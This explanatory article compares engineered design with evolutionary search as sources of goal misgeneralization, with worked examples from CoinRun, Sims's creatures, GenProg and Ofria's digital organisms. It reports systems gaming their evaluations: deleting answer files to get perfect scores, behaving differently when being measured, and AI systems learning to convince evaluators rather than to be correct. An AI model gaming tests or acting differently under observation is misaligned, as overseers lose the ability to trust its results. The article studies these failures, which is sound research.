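# Engineered design and evolutionary search as sources of goal misgeneralization

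## What is goal misgeneralization, and how do design and search differ?

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system that behaved as its makers intended under familiar conditions still acts competently under new ones, but pursues a goal that nobody intended. The standard example is a game-playing program that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand end. The term comes from machine learning, where engineers set up an automatic search to find a system's behaviour instead of writing it out line by line.

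Many other systems come from engineered design, in which people plan the parts and their roles and have reasons to expect the whole to work. Evolutionary search makes a system without such a plan, by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping those that score best. Both methods start from a specification, which is the stated requirement or score that the result has to satisfy. Both also produce systems with design conditions, meaning the range of inputs and surroundings for which people planned, selected or trained them. Evidence is needed to determine whether the two methods lead to different failures outside those conditions, and that evidence is hard to interpret without some exact terms.

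### A genetic algorithm, step by step

The genetic algorithm is the best-known form of evolutionary search. Suppose the task is to find a row of eight binary digits with as many ones as possible. The answer is obvious to a person, but the algorithm receives only a score for each row it tries. The fitness function is the rule that defines this score, and it expresses the specification as a number for each candidate. In this example, the score is the number of ones. The evaluator is the program, simulator or physical test that computes the score.

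A run begins with a population of random candidates, in this case four.

| Candidate | Digits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 01100100 | 3 |
| B | 11010011 | 5 |
| C | 00101110 | 4 |
| D | 10000001 | 2 |

Selection keeps B and C and discards the rest. Crossover then cuts both after the fourth digit and swaps their tails, producing two children, 11011110 (score 6) and 00100011 (score 3). Mutation flips each digit of a child with a small probability, say one in eight. Suppose it flips the third digit of the first child, giving 11111110 (score 7), and the seventh digit of the second, giving 00100001 (score 2). The new population consists of B, C and the two mutated children. Its average score is 4.5, up from 3.5, and its best score is 7, up from 5. In the next round, selection keeps the best child and B, and a cut after the sixth digit would join 111111 to B's last two digits, producing 11111111.

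No step in this loop records why a one is better than a zero. The evaluator returns a number, and selection acts on it. Engineers can replace the digits with a circuit's wiring, a robot controller's settings or a program's text, and the loop stays the same as long as something can score the candidates. The scorer is often a simulator, because physical trials are slow. The difference between the simulator and the world in which the system later runs is called the reality gap.

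Gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI, is also a search, but it usually works on one candidate at a time. It calculates how the score would change with each of a neural network's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour), then moves them all a small step in the direction that improves the score, rather than varying them blindly. For example, with a single parameter *w*, the score −(*w* − 3)² is highest at *w* = 3. At *w* = 0 the slope is 6, so a step of one tenth of the slope moves *w* to 0.6. There the slope is 4.8, so the next step moves *w* to 1.08. Gradient descent needs a score, or a stand-in for it, that changes smoothly with the parameters, while a genetic algorithm can work without one. Some projects run gradient descent inside another search. In neural architecture search, an automated search picks the layout of a network, and gradient descent then trains the parameters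 of each layout.

### Engineered design

The accreditation board ABET defines engineering design as "the process of devising a system, component, or process to meet desired needs". *General Characterization*, a textbook account of engineering, explains that the specifications come from the thing's function, and the function comes from a human need. The operational principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes as how a device realizes its function, is central to this work. In an old thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other, and opens the heater's switch. An engineer can state this before building anything, calculate the temperature at which the switch will open, and often say where the principle stops holding. Alex Flint, who writes on AI alignment, counts such explanations among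 the products of design, while the history of an evolved circuit contains scores rather than explanations.

Design and search differ in degree. ABET describes design as "often iterative", and engineers test and revise all the time. Every evolutionary search also includes some engineered design, because a person chose how to encode the candidates and wrote the fitness function. The distinction is therefore more useful for a particular feature of a system than for the whole system. Somebody may have chosen the feature for a reason, or it may be there because candidates that had it scored well.

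### Two goals that agree until conditions change

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trace public discussion of goal misgeneralization to 2016 and suggest that two works from 2019 were perhaps the first to explicitly distinguish it from ordinary loss of competence. Langosco and colleagues first called it "objective robustness failure", then adopted the current term from a group at DeepMind.

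A compact formal version appears in a paper by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*. Let *R* be the intended goal, written as a reward function, a rule that gives points for what a system does. Let *R′* be some other reward function, *E* the set of training environments, and *E′* a set of new ones. A system misgeneralizes its goal if two things hold:

- on *E*, it behaves like a maximizer of *R′*, which there is also how a maximizer of *R* behaves;
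- on *E′*, it still behaves like a maximizer of *R′*, while a maximizer of *R* would behave differently.

*R′* is then a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal within the design conditions but departs from it elsewhere. A distinguishing case is a situation in which the two goals call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese usually lies in one corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" call for different behaviour only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. Goal misgeneralization can arise even when training includes such mazes, if they are rare.

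Other definitions add conditions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) require that the system behave very poorly on the new distribution, judged by the intended goal, which excludes harmless differences. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) require that the system still be able to do the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the ability. If the system has lost the ability, they count the failure as a capability failure.

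Goal misgeneralization can occur without neural networks, as an example from Shah and colleagues shows. A program books flights for a user, Alice. It searches for three weights, on price, number of stops and night travel, that reproduce her past choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In one past choice she took a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights give these options scores of −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2 rank the same flight first, with scores of 9, 1 and 3. A search that scores candidates by how well they predict this choice would therefore rate both sets equally. Suppose the program must then choose between a non-stop day flight at 3 and a non-stop night flight at 9. Alice's weights give the day flight the higher score, −3 against −12, but the other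 weights give the night flight the higher score, 11 against 3. A program using those other weights would competently book the flight she likes less.

### The CoinRun experiment

Karl Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents perform on levels they weren't trained on, and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left and earns a reward only by collecting the coin at the far right. The level ends when the character collects the coin, hits an obstacle, or reaches the thousandth time step.

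Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 generated versions of these levels for 200 million time steps. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's parameters so that its actions bring more reward. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

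The agent might have learned to move right or to go to the end wall. To test which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". But the critic, a second part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates for positions at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates.

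When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for moved coins far more reliably, and increasing that percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

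The usual retelling overstates how clear it is that the original agent ignored the coin. The agent missed the coin less often than the calculated baseline for an agent that cannot see it. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed the reward. Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting their own company's remedy, reported that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, while a script that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50%. They thought the agent's better avoidance of hazards could explain the gap. The agent probably collected most of the coins by chance along its route, so a success rate near 60% is weak evidence that an agent is aiming at coins.

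Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the trainers meant "line" and not "yellow thing", and the training data doesn't settle which. The intended goal depends on what people have in mind, and a formula containing *R* can make it look more precise than it is.

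### Three kinds of failure

In CoinRun, the reward was specified correctly, because the agent received it only for collecting coins. Specification exploitation is a different failure, in which a system scores well on the specification without doing what its author intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The systems' scores rose because they were based on the evaluators' approval. According to Langosco and colleagues, the practical difference is that a system that exploits a flawed reward receives a lot of it, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal receives little once conditions change.

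In a capability failure, a system loses competence outside the design conditions and does not competently pursue any goal. Shah and colleagues produced both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in the same simulated world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance, and it trained alongside a bot that visited them correctly. It learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it showed goal misgeneralization by skilfully following that partner past every obstacle. It continued as its reward fell, even though past reward was among its inputs. The goal misgeneralization reduced the agent's reward far more than the capability failure did. Following the wrong partner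 earned a heavily negative reward, while standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues also produced a capability failure in CoinRun itself, by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

Real cases can be hard to classify as either goal misgeneralization or a flawed specification. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fit the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training. If the raters would have rewarded the shoplifting advice, the specification was at fault. Classifying the case therefore requires knowing what the feedback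 was, as well as what the model answered.

### When does an artefact have a goal?

The CoinRun agent is a fixed mathematical function from pixels to button presses, so the claim that it pursues a goal needs a defence. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines two behavioural signs of a goal proposed by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same end state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state. A marble in a bowl meets both conditions, since it rolls back to the bottom wherever it is pushed, yet nobody thinks the marble has a goal. Bedau considers several added conditions, finds that each still counts some pendulum as goal-directed or excludes some living system, and concludes that no purely descriptive test can succeed.

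A less ambitious approach is to ask which description explains the behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two. One treats the system as a device, a table of responses to inputs, and the other as an agent that acts to achieve some goal. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

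A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws predict its path more simply than a wish to reach the ground does. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves counts as an agent, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a good deal, while a description of its mechanism is a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case. Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison and tested it on paths across a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered until they hit a memorized route. The test thus distinguished goal misgeneralization from capability failure, but the researchers had written the paths to imitate each failure, and they concede that the calculation soon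 becomes intractable in larger environments.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may block a pipe perfectly just because it happens to be the right size. On their account, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. This excludes the rock, which would not change if the pipe were wider, and a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater were rewired to cool. It also generally excludes a trained network with frozen parameters. The thermostat together with its designers does adapt, as does the network together with its training. On this view, simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, whether that was design or search. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether Orseau's method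 can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

For sorting failures, a weaker and purely behavioural sense of "goal" is enough. A system has a goal in this sense if it steers towards the same outcome across varied situations, so that we can use the outcome to predict what it will do in untested ones. Shah and colleagues also require no inner representation of the goal and no desire. The CoinRun agent qualifies because it reached the right-hand end of levels it had never met. Brown and Young (2026) give broader support in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and offered each one 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. Although nothing in training required the agents' preferences to be orderly, Brown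 and Young could give every object a single score for each agent and predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of pairs held back from the fitting.

An electronic circuit that filters noise, or a patch (a small change to a program that repairs a bug), usually has a function but no goal. Its function is what it is for, which depends on the role that people or a selection process gave it. The circuit does not find another route to a clean signal when something blocks the usual one. If heat distorts its output, the electrical explanation is complete, and the failure is a capability failure. Shah and colleagues use "goal misgeneralization" more broadly, applying it to image classifiers such as one that learned to detect snow instead of wolves. That classifier competently computes the wrong thing, but it does not act to bring about an outcome, so by the behavioural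 test it has learned a proxy feature but has no proxy goal.

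## How have evolutionary searches exploited the specifications they were given?

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that specification exploitation is probably the most common way in which evolutionary search surprises its users. The paper's organizers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists and received over 90 submissions. They published 32 stories from the work of more than 50 researchers, the first collection of this kind that they knew of. Contributors became co-authors, so most of the accounts come from people who ran the experiments. According to the 2020 journal version, the stories had previously circulated mainly by word of mouth, and researchers had treated exploits as bugs, fixed them and reported the experiments that worked afterwards.

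In different cases, the search exploited the scoring formula, the simulator, a regularity in the tests, or the procedure that ran them. Which of these it exploited affects what has to change to fix the fault, and whether anyone would notice the fault while conditions stayed the same.

### The score

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved the joints, and the search varied bodies and networks together. Sims wanted the creatures to walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search instead produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

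A tall body has potential energy just by standing, and falling turns that energy into speed. If a rigid pole 20 metres high topples without slipping, its centre ends up 10 metres to one side of where it began. The pole therefore averages one metre per second over the ten-second trial, with no muscles or control. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, so a mutation that lengthens a block raises the score immediately, whereas walking needs limbs and a controller that work together.

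Sims fixed the test by letting each creature collapse before scoring began. The simulation ran without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. The fix worked, and later runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped and shuffled. When two creatures competed for a cube, Sims also made taller creatures start farther away so that they could not win by falling onto it. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes video outtakes of the unexpected ways of cheating.

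Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and the search exploited two scoring rules in a row. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but it sometimes produced a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored almost nothing. But some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. Since the foot was the block that had started lowest, its height counted as a jump.

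Sims had scored jumping by the height of whichever part was lowest at the time. Krcah's pole would have scored low under that rule, because its head was near the ground when its foot was high. Lehman and colleagues do not report whether or how Krcah closed the second loophole.

A score can also omit something that experts take for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as the solutions that an earlier, non-evolutionary optimization had found to be probably the best. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but they described chaotic piles of polyhedral rock that an expert rejected at once. The experts had not thought of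 these solutions, so they had not excluded them.

### The simulator

Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake landing aircraft. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the pressure on the drums. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) gives the requirements. The aircraft weigh between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms, arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second with up to 88.1 million joules of energy, and must stop within 335 metres. The pilot must not decelerate at more than 2.8 times the acceleration due to gravity.

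Stopping the most energetic aircraft within 335 metres takes an average force of about 263,000 newtons (its energy divided by the distance). The same force would slow a 4,000-kilogram aircraft at about 6.7 *g*, far beyond the pilot's limit. A good program therefore has to adjust the pressure to the aircraft's mass, which it must estimate from the drum's motion.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They had exploited an overflow, an error that occurs when a number is too large for the memory set aside for it. The stored number can then roll over to zero, as a three-digit mileage counter does after 999. The programs braked so hard that the simulator recorded the enormous force on the aircraft and pilot as zero and gave a perfect score.

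Lehman and colleagues do not describe the repair, but the failures in Feldt's later published experiments suggest, though they do not prove, that the overflow no longer helped. Feldt ran 400 programs on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed, and they failed in ways one would expect from a hard problem. The failures clustered in three regions. Programs often braked light, fast aircraft too sharply, for example, and let some of the most energetic ones run too far. Feldt (1998) described a related experiment in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* and called the evaluation environment "a single point of failure", because it judges every program the search produces.

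Evolutionary searches can also exploit simulation errors that are negligible in ordinary motion. Sims's first simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. For a weight on a spring, this method multiplies the energy by 1 + (*ωh*)² at every step, where *h* is the length of the step and *ω* measures how fast the weight oscillates. If *ωh* is 0.01, a hundred steps add about 1% to the energy. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, a hundred steps multiply the energy by 2.7.

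When Sims tried to evolve swimming, some creatures gained free energy of this kind by rapidly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures he selected for jumping exploited a different error. When they knocked the corners of two of their own parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw them into the air. Sims patched the faults, and the creatures that evolved afterwards moved without violating the laws of physics.

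Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During a longer step, a robot's lowest cells could sink further into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, which added energy and made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

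Cheney's team increased the damping at contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how they calculated the time step. Lehman and colleagues don't report that the vibrating robots returned after these changes. The same system also produced robots that crawled like inchworms and galloped like horses.

Patching was less successful when William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Their checks had presumably covered arrangements physicists normally consider, while the search could propose any arrangement the program could represent.

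### A regularity in the tests

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They evolved simulated organisms that had to eat nutritious items and avoid poisonous ones. The researchers wanted each organism to learn during its lifetime which items were safe, rather than inherit that knowledge, so they randomly reassigned the items as food or poison in every generation.

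During this work, the researchers found high-scoring networks that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks only had to reverse the most recent reward, eating one item and skipping the next. Random reassignment had kept networks from inheriting the answers, but it had not removed this simpler shortcut.

The researchers fixed the problem by presenting the items in random order, which Lehman and colleagues report worked easily. In the published experiment, an organism meets two nutritious and two poisonous items each day, which can come in six possible orders. An organism that eats every other item, starting with the first, gets all four right in one order, none in another and two in each of the other four. It averages two out of four, the same as guessing.

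Neither the networks' scores nor the organisms' choices of food, which were correct, revealed the shortcut. The networks' structure revealed it, because they had too few connections to learn the task in the intended way. By contrast, Krcah could tell that the tall creatures weren't jumping just by watching them.

### The evaluation procedure

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolutionary search, using a fitness function that counts how many tests a candidate program passes. MIT Lincoln Lab tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list has no items out of order. To exclude this solution, the tests also needed to check that the output contained the same items as the input.

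In other GenProg experiments, candidates scored higher the more closely their output matched the correct answers, which researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many clearly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran. Without those files, the test function gave perfect scores to that program and its peers, so selection could no longer distinguish good repairs from bad ones. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping did not count towards the limit.

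The GenProg researchers changed the fitness functions or prohibited certain actions. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases the changes eventually led to properly repaired programs. This may have taken several attempts, but they do not say how many. Similar exploits occur in program searches where a language model proposes the variations.

Charles Ofria needed three attempts to close a loophole in an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. No formula scored these organisms. Those that copied themselves faster left more descendants, and performing certain computational tasks sped up their copying. Ofria wanted to study how they became robust to harmful mutations, without faster copying confusing the results. So the system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted any mutant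 that was faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then rose. The isolated test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but still copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. The change helped, but speeds continued to rise because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. In a simplified version, an organism performs a task with probability *p*. It passes a single test by not performing the task, which has probability 1 − *p*, and afterwards receives a fraction *p* of the possible benefit. Its expected share of the benefit is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. An organism that always performs the task gets nothing,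 because the test always removes it.

Ofria finally solved the problem by replacing the separate test. He tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and immediately removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors, so organisms could no longer pass by behaving differently during a brief measurement.

### Which of these cases are goal misgeneralization?

Nearly all of these cases are specification exploitation. Sims's creatures fell over in the same simulated world, and under the same score, used to select them, so the fault appeared without any change in conditions. Krcah's towers never jumped, even in the tests used to select them, which rules out goal misgeneralization. The exploits aren't capability failures either, since they worked under the design conditions.

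Installing one of Feldt's overflow-exploiting programs on a real runway would not change the classification. The reality gap would have serious consequences, because a real cable and pilot would experience the force that the simulator had recorded as zero. But the program would brake just as violently as it had in the simulator, so its unintended behaviour would not be new.

Ofria's organisms exploited the combination of two environments. The test removed fast copiers, and the main population favoured any that got through. The organisms look more like a case of goal misgeneralization because they behaved differently in the test than outside it, but both environments were part of the design conditions because selection took place in both.

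The alternating networks come closest to goal misgeneralization. While food and poison alternated, the networks ate the food and left the poison, much as the CoinRun agent collected coins in training. Shuffling the sequence would distinguish them from networks that had learned which items are safe, because only the latter would still choose correctly. In both experiments, the researchers' remedy was to vary the feature that had always stayed the same.

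Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends partly on what the researchers intended. If they wanted the organisms to eat food and avoid poison, it could count, because the networks did this under the design conditions and would fail only outside them. If they wanted the organisms to learn, they never did, and this is specification exploitation like the other cases. The second reading fits the study's aim better, although the score measured only what the organisms ate.

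The case also lacks evidence of a goal. A network that eats every other item is following a rhythm and does not adjust its behaviour to reach an outcome, so it has learned a proxy rule rather than a proxy goal. Lehman and colleagues describe no trial in which researchers gave the evolved networks a shuffled sequence. The CoinRun researchers ran the corresponding test on their agents, although the result for the evolved networks is easy to predict.

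### How strong is the evidence?

The individual explanations are fairly convincing because, in several cases, the researchers removed a specific fault and the strange behaviour disappeared. The collection is much weaker evidence of how often evolutionary search exploits its specification. The organizers asked for anecdotes about surprises and then chose what they called a "greatest hits" collection, which excluded runs that produced satisfactory results without surprises.

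There is also no count of the runs behind the stories. About 90 submissions could come from a field in which one run in ten goes wrong, or one in ten thousand. Researchers can keep such counts, as Feldt did in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (1998), which reports evolving 435 versions of the braking program and analysing how they failed. But the account of the overflow does not include the number of runs that exploited it.

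Publishing habits bias the record in the opposite direction. Researchers usually describe the final, successful version of an experiment, so an exploit that they found and fixed may never appear in print. For example, the published design of Ellefsen and colleagues already has the items in random order. Journals therefore probably contain too few exploits, while a collection of anecdotes contains almost nothing else, so neither can show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common in evolutionary search. They also suggest surveying researchers to find out how often it happens, which would be a better basis for that conclusion.

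Exploits would be hard to count even with complete records, because the same kind of result can be welcome or unwelcome. Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for fast ways for a six-legged robot to walk, including gaits in which its feet rarely touched the ground. They thought walking with no foot contact would be impossible, but the search produced a simulated robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, yet, like Sims's falling creatures, the robot achieved a high score by means nobody had foreseen. The difference is that Cully's team was happy with the result. To count exploits fairly, researchers would need to write down, before each run, what they would accept as success.

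The most serious gap in these anecdotes is that nobody gave the same specifications to human designers, so they cannot show how large the difference from engineered design is. People would plausibly do better, because a programmer repairing a sorting program knows what sorting is for and would not return an empty list even if the tests allowed it. People who write tests rely on that knowledge, often without noticing. But people also exploit measures when they have an incentive to, as lawyers do when they look for loopholes. Researchers have since compared machine-made and human patches directly in program repair.

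Both methods applied to the lens problem were automated searches. Feldt considered comparing the evolved braking programs with programs that people write, but left open whether the two kinds fail on the same inputs. If they do not, the three regions where the evolved programs failed may reflect the method that produced the programs more than the difficulty of stopping an aircraft. Feldt also pointed out that when several human teams write programs from one specification, an error in that specification can affect all of their programs, however independently the teams work.

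## How can selection leave a system with the wrong goal when the specification is right?

Better scoring functions, simulators and tests would have prevented almost all the exploits that Lehman and colleagues collected, but they would not rule out goal misgeneralization. Even with a correct specification and an accurate evaluator, a search can produce a system with the wrong goal, because different goals can earn the same score.

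Suppose an evolutionary search gives each mouse in the cheese mazes a point for reaching the cheese, which is what the researchers want, and the cheese is in the top left corner of every maze. Mice that head for the cheese and mice that head for the corner score the same, because selection depends only on where they go. Their behavior differs only once someone moves the cheese. Which kind takes over the population depends on other factors, such as which one random variation produces more often, or which one works better with the mouse's limited eyesight and memory. Heading for the corner, for example, doesn't require recognizing cheese.

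Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Their proof covers cases where a proxy goal and the intended goal require the same behaviour in all the training conditions. If a training method could produce any agent that is fully competent in those conditions, it could produce one that pursues the proxy goal elsewhere. In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. Even if every verdict in training is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the training equally well. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

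The proof shows only that selection can produce the wrong goal. The likelihood depends on how often the right and wrong goals conflict during selection and which one the search finds more easily.

### How many episodes does it take to tell two goals apart?

Design conditions often include a few distinguishing cases. Suppose they occur with frequency *a*, and the evaluator scores each candidate on *n* independent episodes. The probability that a candidate meets no distinguishing case is (1 − *a*)^*n*. If one maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner and each mouse runs through 100 mazes, a mouse has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never meeting such a maze. The table gives the probability for other values of *a* and *n*.

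| Frequency of distinguishing cases | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one distinguishing case, an evaluation needs about 3/*a* episodes, or 3,000 if *a* is 0.001.

Distinguishing cases come up far more often in the search as a whole than for any one candidate. If 200 mice run 100 mazes each, a generation covers 20,000 mazes, of which about 20 are distinguishing cases. But those 20 are spread across about 19 different mice. The scores of the other 181 contain no information about which goal they have, and a corner-seeker that does meet a distinguishing case usually loses only one point in a hundred.

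Noise makes such a small loss hard to detect. Suppose a cheese-seeking mouse sometimes gets lost and succeeds in 90% of all mazes, while a corner-seeking mouse succeeds in 90% of the ordinary mazes and none of the distinguishing ones. If *a* is 0.001, their true success rates are 90% and 89.91%. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 3 percentage points, more than thirty times the gap, so the cheese-seeker would win only about 51% of comparisons if ties are split evenly. For the gap to reach two standard errors, each mouse would need about 890,000 episodes. With *a* at 0.01 it would need about 9,200, and with *a* at 0.1 about 120. Making the distinguishing cases ten times as common cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor of nearly a hundred. Running both mice through the same mazes also removes some of the noise, to the extent that they get lost in the same places.

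Over many generations of selection, a small advantage can accumulate, but so can the effects of chance. Suppose a population of 100 starts with half of each kind, parents reproduce in proportion to their true success rates, and no mutation turns one kind into the other. By a standard approximation from population genetics, one kind takes over after about 140 generations on average, and the cheese-seekers take over in only about 52% of runs. In a population of 10,000, the cheese-seekers would take over almost every time, but they would need thousands of generations.

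Rare cases cause a similar problem for gradient descent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training as a process that finds some policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a margin ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 point in distinguishing ones. If distinguishing levels make up a fraction *a* of training, the policy's average loss is at most *a*, and training may stop there if *a* is no larger than ε. For example, if ε is 0.01 and *a* is 0.001, the policy loses at most 0.001 on average in training. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing and it loses more than half a point in each, its average loss is then more than 0.45.

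### Which goal does a search find first?

When two goals score almost equally well, selection can favour the one that is easier to reach. In a genetic algorithm that starts from random binary digits, about half the first population will have a behaviour that needs one particular digit, but only about 1 in 32 will have one that needs five. Ellefsen and colleagues found alternating networks with almost no connections, which probably had this kind of head start over networks that learned which food was safe.

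Brown and Young measured which goals gradient descent reaches when several fit the training. Each agent saw an image of a small maze containing one object, such as a red cross. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. With only one object present, "go to the red cross", "go to any cross" and "go to anything red" all earned the same reward. Twelve of the 108 agents trained on one object each for 3 million steps. The other 96 were copies of these twelve that then trained on a second object.

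In tests with pairs of objects, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across the single-object agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. The reward was equally ambiguous for every agent, so their preferences differed because this kind of network learned some features more easily than others.

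Earlier training also mattered. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond before the red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Because it already preferred red, it went to the red cross much of the time, so there was less pressure to learn the shape.

Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It gives each object a value, which is the sum of the values of its shape and colour. Training on an object *g* raises the value of *g* to a target level, and raises the value of another object *x* according to how similar the two are. If all values start at zero, *x* ends up with the fraction

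(*x* · *K* · *g*) / (*g* · *K* · *g*)

of the value of *g*. Here *x* and *g* are lists of ones and zeros that mark which features each object has, and *K* is a table of similarities between features, fitted to the agents' behaviour. In the fitted table, the entry for cross with itself is 8.9, for red with itself 4.5, and for diamond with itself 3.5. Training on a red cross then gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value, and a red diamond only 29%. Training on a red diamond gives the red cross 42% of the target value, so a second stage on the red cross has only the remaining 58% to add.

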